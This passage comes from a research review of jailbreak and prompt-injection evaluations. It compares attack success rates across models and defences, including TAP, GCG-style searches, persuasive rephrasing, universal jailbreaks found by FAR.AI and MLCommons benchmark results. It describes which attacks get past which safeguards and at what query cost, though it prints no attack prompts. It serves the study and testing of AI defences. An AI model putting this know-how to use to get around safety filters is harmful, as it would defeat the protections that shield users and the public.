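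| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini without any defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would also have measured 0%, even if the defence had no effect.

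The jump from static to adaptive rates comes partly from the number of attempts. The static attack is one fixed template, while the search could send up to 800 queries for each scenario. The MELON results better show how much information about the defence adds. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search scored 76% with no information about MELON and 95% when the attacker model was given a description of how it worked. Most of the success therefore came from searching with feedback from the target, and information about the defence added 19 percentage points.

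The GPT-5 Mini rates are also well below the headline figure. Nasr and colleagues believe, but did not test, that a larger budget would raise them. This is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary considerably between runs. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the human competitors attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on each. An adaptive rate is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

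Adaptive testing may also become easier. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that started from more than 30 search methods and devised stronger ones, and it proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum test for a defence.

### Is unlimited tailoring a fair test?

One objection is that these tests overstate the practical risk. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and they test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Most people who misuse a chatbot will not train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. They may paste in a jailbreak they found online, and a defence that stops only those attempts still prevents some harm. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend detectors as a useful but limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

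The attacker chooses a method after the developer has chosen the defence. A developer can train a model to resist every attack in a public collection, but an attacker can look for one outside it. Computer security specialists have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The effort of tailoring an attack can also be spread over many uses. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their templates for models rather than for individual requests, so one skilled person could write a template that many unskilled people then use.

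The objection is strongest for attacks that need access most attackers lack. A 100% success rate from altered embeddings is almost no evidence of the risk from users of a commercial chatbot. The objection is much weaker for attacks that need only a few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed. Spotlighting raised the median to 14, which would hardly deter anyone. PIGuard raised it to 46 and kept the search from ever succeeding in 29% of cases, but the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the average effort.

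Figures like these are a better answer to the objection than a single success rate at a very large budget, because they show how much work a defence adds for the attacker. They still depend on how good the attack is. In April 2025 IRIS had a 25% success rate, which could have suggested that circuit breakers stopped most attacks made of ordinary tokens. Six months later, the reinforcement-learning attack, which also used only text, had a 100% success rate.

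## Rates for newer models under common tests

Papers that introduce attacks are a poor basis for comparing models, because each uses its own requests, target models and judge. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

### Thirty rebuilt attacks

Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild each attack. One agent wrote a specification from the paper, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the specification. The researchers then ran each attack under the conditions of its own paper, as far as they could match them, and compared the two success rates. The reproduced rates were 0.26 percentage points higher on average, a small figure mainly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Individual reproduced rates ranged from 16 points below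 the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average size of the difference was 5.7 points.

The procedure also raised the average. If an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent looked for faults and tried to fix them, but attacks that exceeded their published rates were not checked this way. The extra step raised the rates of six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which adds 1.7 points to the average over all 30. Without it, the average difference would have been about −1.5 points. That difference is still small, which suggests that most of the published rates are accurate for the requests and judges used.

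A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because a low success rate may mean only that the original paper left out a detail. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared a version rebuilt from the paper alone with one that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was 49 percentage points.

In the common test, the mean success rate over the 30 attacks was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Part of the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 probably comes from the choice of attacks. The newest GPT model in the original paper's main results was GPT-4o for 19 of the 30 attacks and GPT-5.1 for none. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so attacks that succeed on GPT-4o are overrepresented in the collection.

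The means also don't show the large differences between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six attacks scored 0% and one scored 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks scored 0%, but one called Mousetrap scored 82%.

The mean estimates the success rate of someone who picks one of these attacks at random, and the maximum estimates the success rate of someone who already knows which attack works best on that model. If Fang and colleagues had added ten useless attacks, the mean for GPT-OSS-120B would have fallen below 7%, while the maximum would have stayed at 82%. The mean is a reasonable guide to how well a model resists attacks from people who know little about the model. The maximum matters more for requests where even a few harmful answers could be disastrous. Even the maximum understates what a persistent attacker could do, because the attacker can try a second method on the requests where the first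 one failed.

### Release date and capability

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. The judge counted a response as a success only if it fully answered the original request, so vacuous answers are unlikely to explain the pattern.

However, some of the low rates reflected limited capability rather than safety. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow the complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. Such a model could become easier to jailbreak as it becomes more capable, unless its safety training improves too.

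When a language model writes the attacks, its capability also affects success rates. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four such attacks, including PAIR and TAP. They removed the attacker models' safety training so that none would refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

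More capable attackers succeeded more often. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line of the form

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a + b × gap

where the gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, after the same transformation of both scores, and a and b are constants for that target. On this model, an attack that uses the same attacker year after year will score lower and lower on new targets. An attacker who upgrades could keep the rate up.

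Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected for their capability, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the overall fit for targets. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and he credits developers' investment in safeguards for the improvements. His explanation fits the early Llama models well. It could also account for part of the trend in the other models, since the more capable ones are mostly newer and their developers may have worked harder on safety.

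### Three Claude models in 2026

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. The last two rows of the table leave out attempts that got an empty reply.

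| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP, non-empty replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rephrasing, non-empty replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The static disguises were six fixed ways of encoding, splitting up or reframing a request. Franco counted each disguise as a separate attempt, so the static disguise rates are shares of attempts, while the TAP rates are shares of requests. If every success had come from a different request, at least one disguise would have worked on 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below the TAP rates.

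Here too, the averages hide large differences between types of request. On cybersecurity requests, TAP scored 11.4% on Opus 4.8 but about 1% on the two Fable models. On requests about psychological manipulation, TAP and persuasive rephrasing together scored 45.6% on Fable 5.1. The order of the models also depends on how strict the judging is. Opus 4.8 has the highest combined rate for the two attacks when one or two votes are enough for a success, but Fable 5.1 does when three or more are required.

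Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after its predecessor and with a different attacker model, which may be why it looks less robust. An uncensored version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. The model that guided TAP's search also changed. Going by the results of Panfilov and colleagues, a more capable attacker would raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker.

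Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, but the success rate rose eighteenfold for persuasive rephrasing and less than twofold for TAP. This is some evidence of a real weakness to persuasion. However, persuasive rephrasing gives the attacker model a single try with no feedback, so its success may depend more than TAP's on how well that model writes. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

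The empty replies make the rates harder to interpret. The headline rate is

headline rate = share of attempts with a reply × success rate among replies

The two rates in the table imply that about 52% of TAP attempts on Fable 5 got a reply, compared with 84% on Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at almost the same rate on both models. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted TAP better largely because it declined to answer more often.

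An empty reply could come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks the request or the answer. Franco used the models through a hosted interface and saw only what it returned, so the results cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of outside filters. Leaving out the empty replies does not fix this, because if a filter blocks the most obviously harmful prompts, the remaining prompts for Fable 5 are a different selection from those for Opus 4.8. The headline rate better reflects what an attacker can get from the service, whatever caused the empty replies.

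### How easily an attacker finds a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find one fixed attack that works across an area of misuse. In June and July 2026, the researchers built attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and a specialist in attacking models chose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

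To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set. The table shows how many passed the final test. The costs are for the random search. The lower bounds for the last two models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

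| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the chosen combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

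Grok 4.5 was not clearly safer than the older Grok 4.3. Ten of the specialist's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but they don't rule out weaker successes. An attack that works on half the requests in a domain counts as a failure under the 75% rule. The automated judge also missed 24% of real successes when checked against human labels. If it missed that share everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final test.

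Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues also excluded GCG and every other method that searches for an attack by repeatedly querying the target or reading its internals. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which tested 15 models, gives some idea of the possible difference. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4, while attacks that continued over several turns succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time. On three Amazon models, however, the longer attacks did worse than single messages.

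This helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, while TAP had a 5.0% success rate against it in Franco's test. TAP adapts its prompts to each request and reply, while FAR.AI's attacks had to work unchanged on most requests in a domain. Franco's requests also covered many less dangerous subjects, where developers may have put less effort into safeguards.

In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple, hand-made attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, reused unchanged. These rates do not come from an automated search, but they show that a perfect refusal rate on direct requests is a poor guide to how a model handles attacks.

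### TAP from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1

TAP is one of the few attacks with published rates for several generations of models. The table combines results from TAP's developers, from Fang and colleagues, and from Franco.

| Target | Source | Requests | Judge | TAP success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TAP's developers | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 86% |
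| GPT-5.1 | Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Franco | 7,826 varied requests | Four of five models | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Franco | 7,826 varied requests | Four of five models | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Franco | 7,826 varied requests | Four of five models | 8.8% |

Switching the judge from one GPT model to another is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 86% to 0%. Fang and colleagues' reimplementation of TAP clearly did not work on GPT-5.1. This does not show that GPT-5.1 is robust in general, since another attack in the same test scored 94%. TAP may have failed partly because its attacker model was too weak for the newer target.

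GPT-5.1 and the Claude models come from different companies, and the two studies used different requests and judges, so the rise from 0% on GPT-5.1 to between 5% and 9% on the Claude models does not mean that models became less robust. Franco's attacker models were uncensored and relatively recent, and his version of TAP searched only three levels deep. Even the last three rows are not strictly comparable with each other, because of the empty replies and the changed attacker model.

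### The gap between plain and disguised requests

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much attacks worsen a model's behaviour. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then with single-message attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

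Nearly all of the average gap came from the smaller models. The three with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that such models may be robust, may fail to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as R2D2 apparently did with GCG suffixes. Errors by the automated judge could also explain the result.

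An unsafe model can also have a small gap, because a model that already answers most harmful requests without a jailbreak has little room to get worse. The fall in the gap from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57 points is not clear evidence of a trend, because MLCommons changed how it chose the models, requests and attacks and how it judged the responses.
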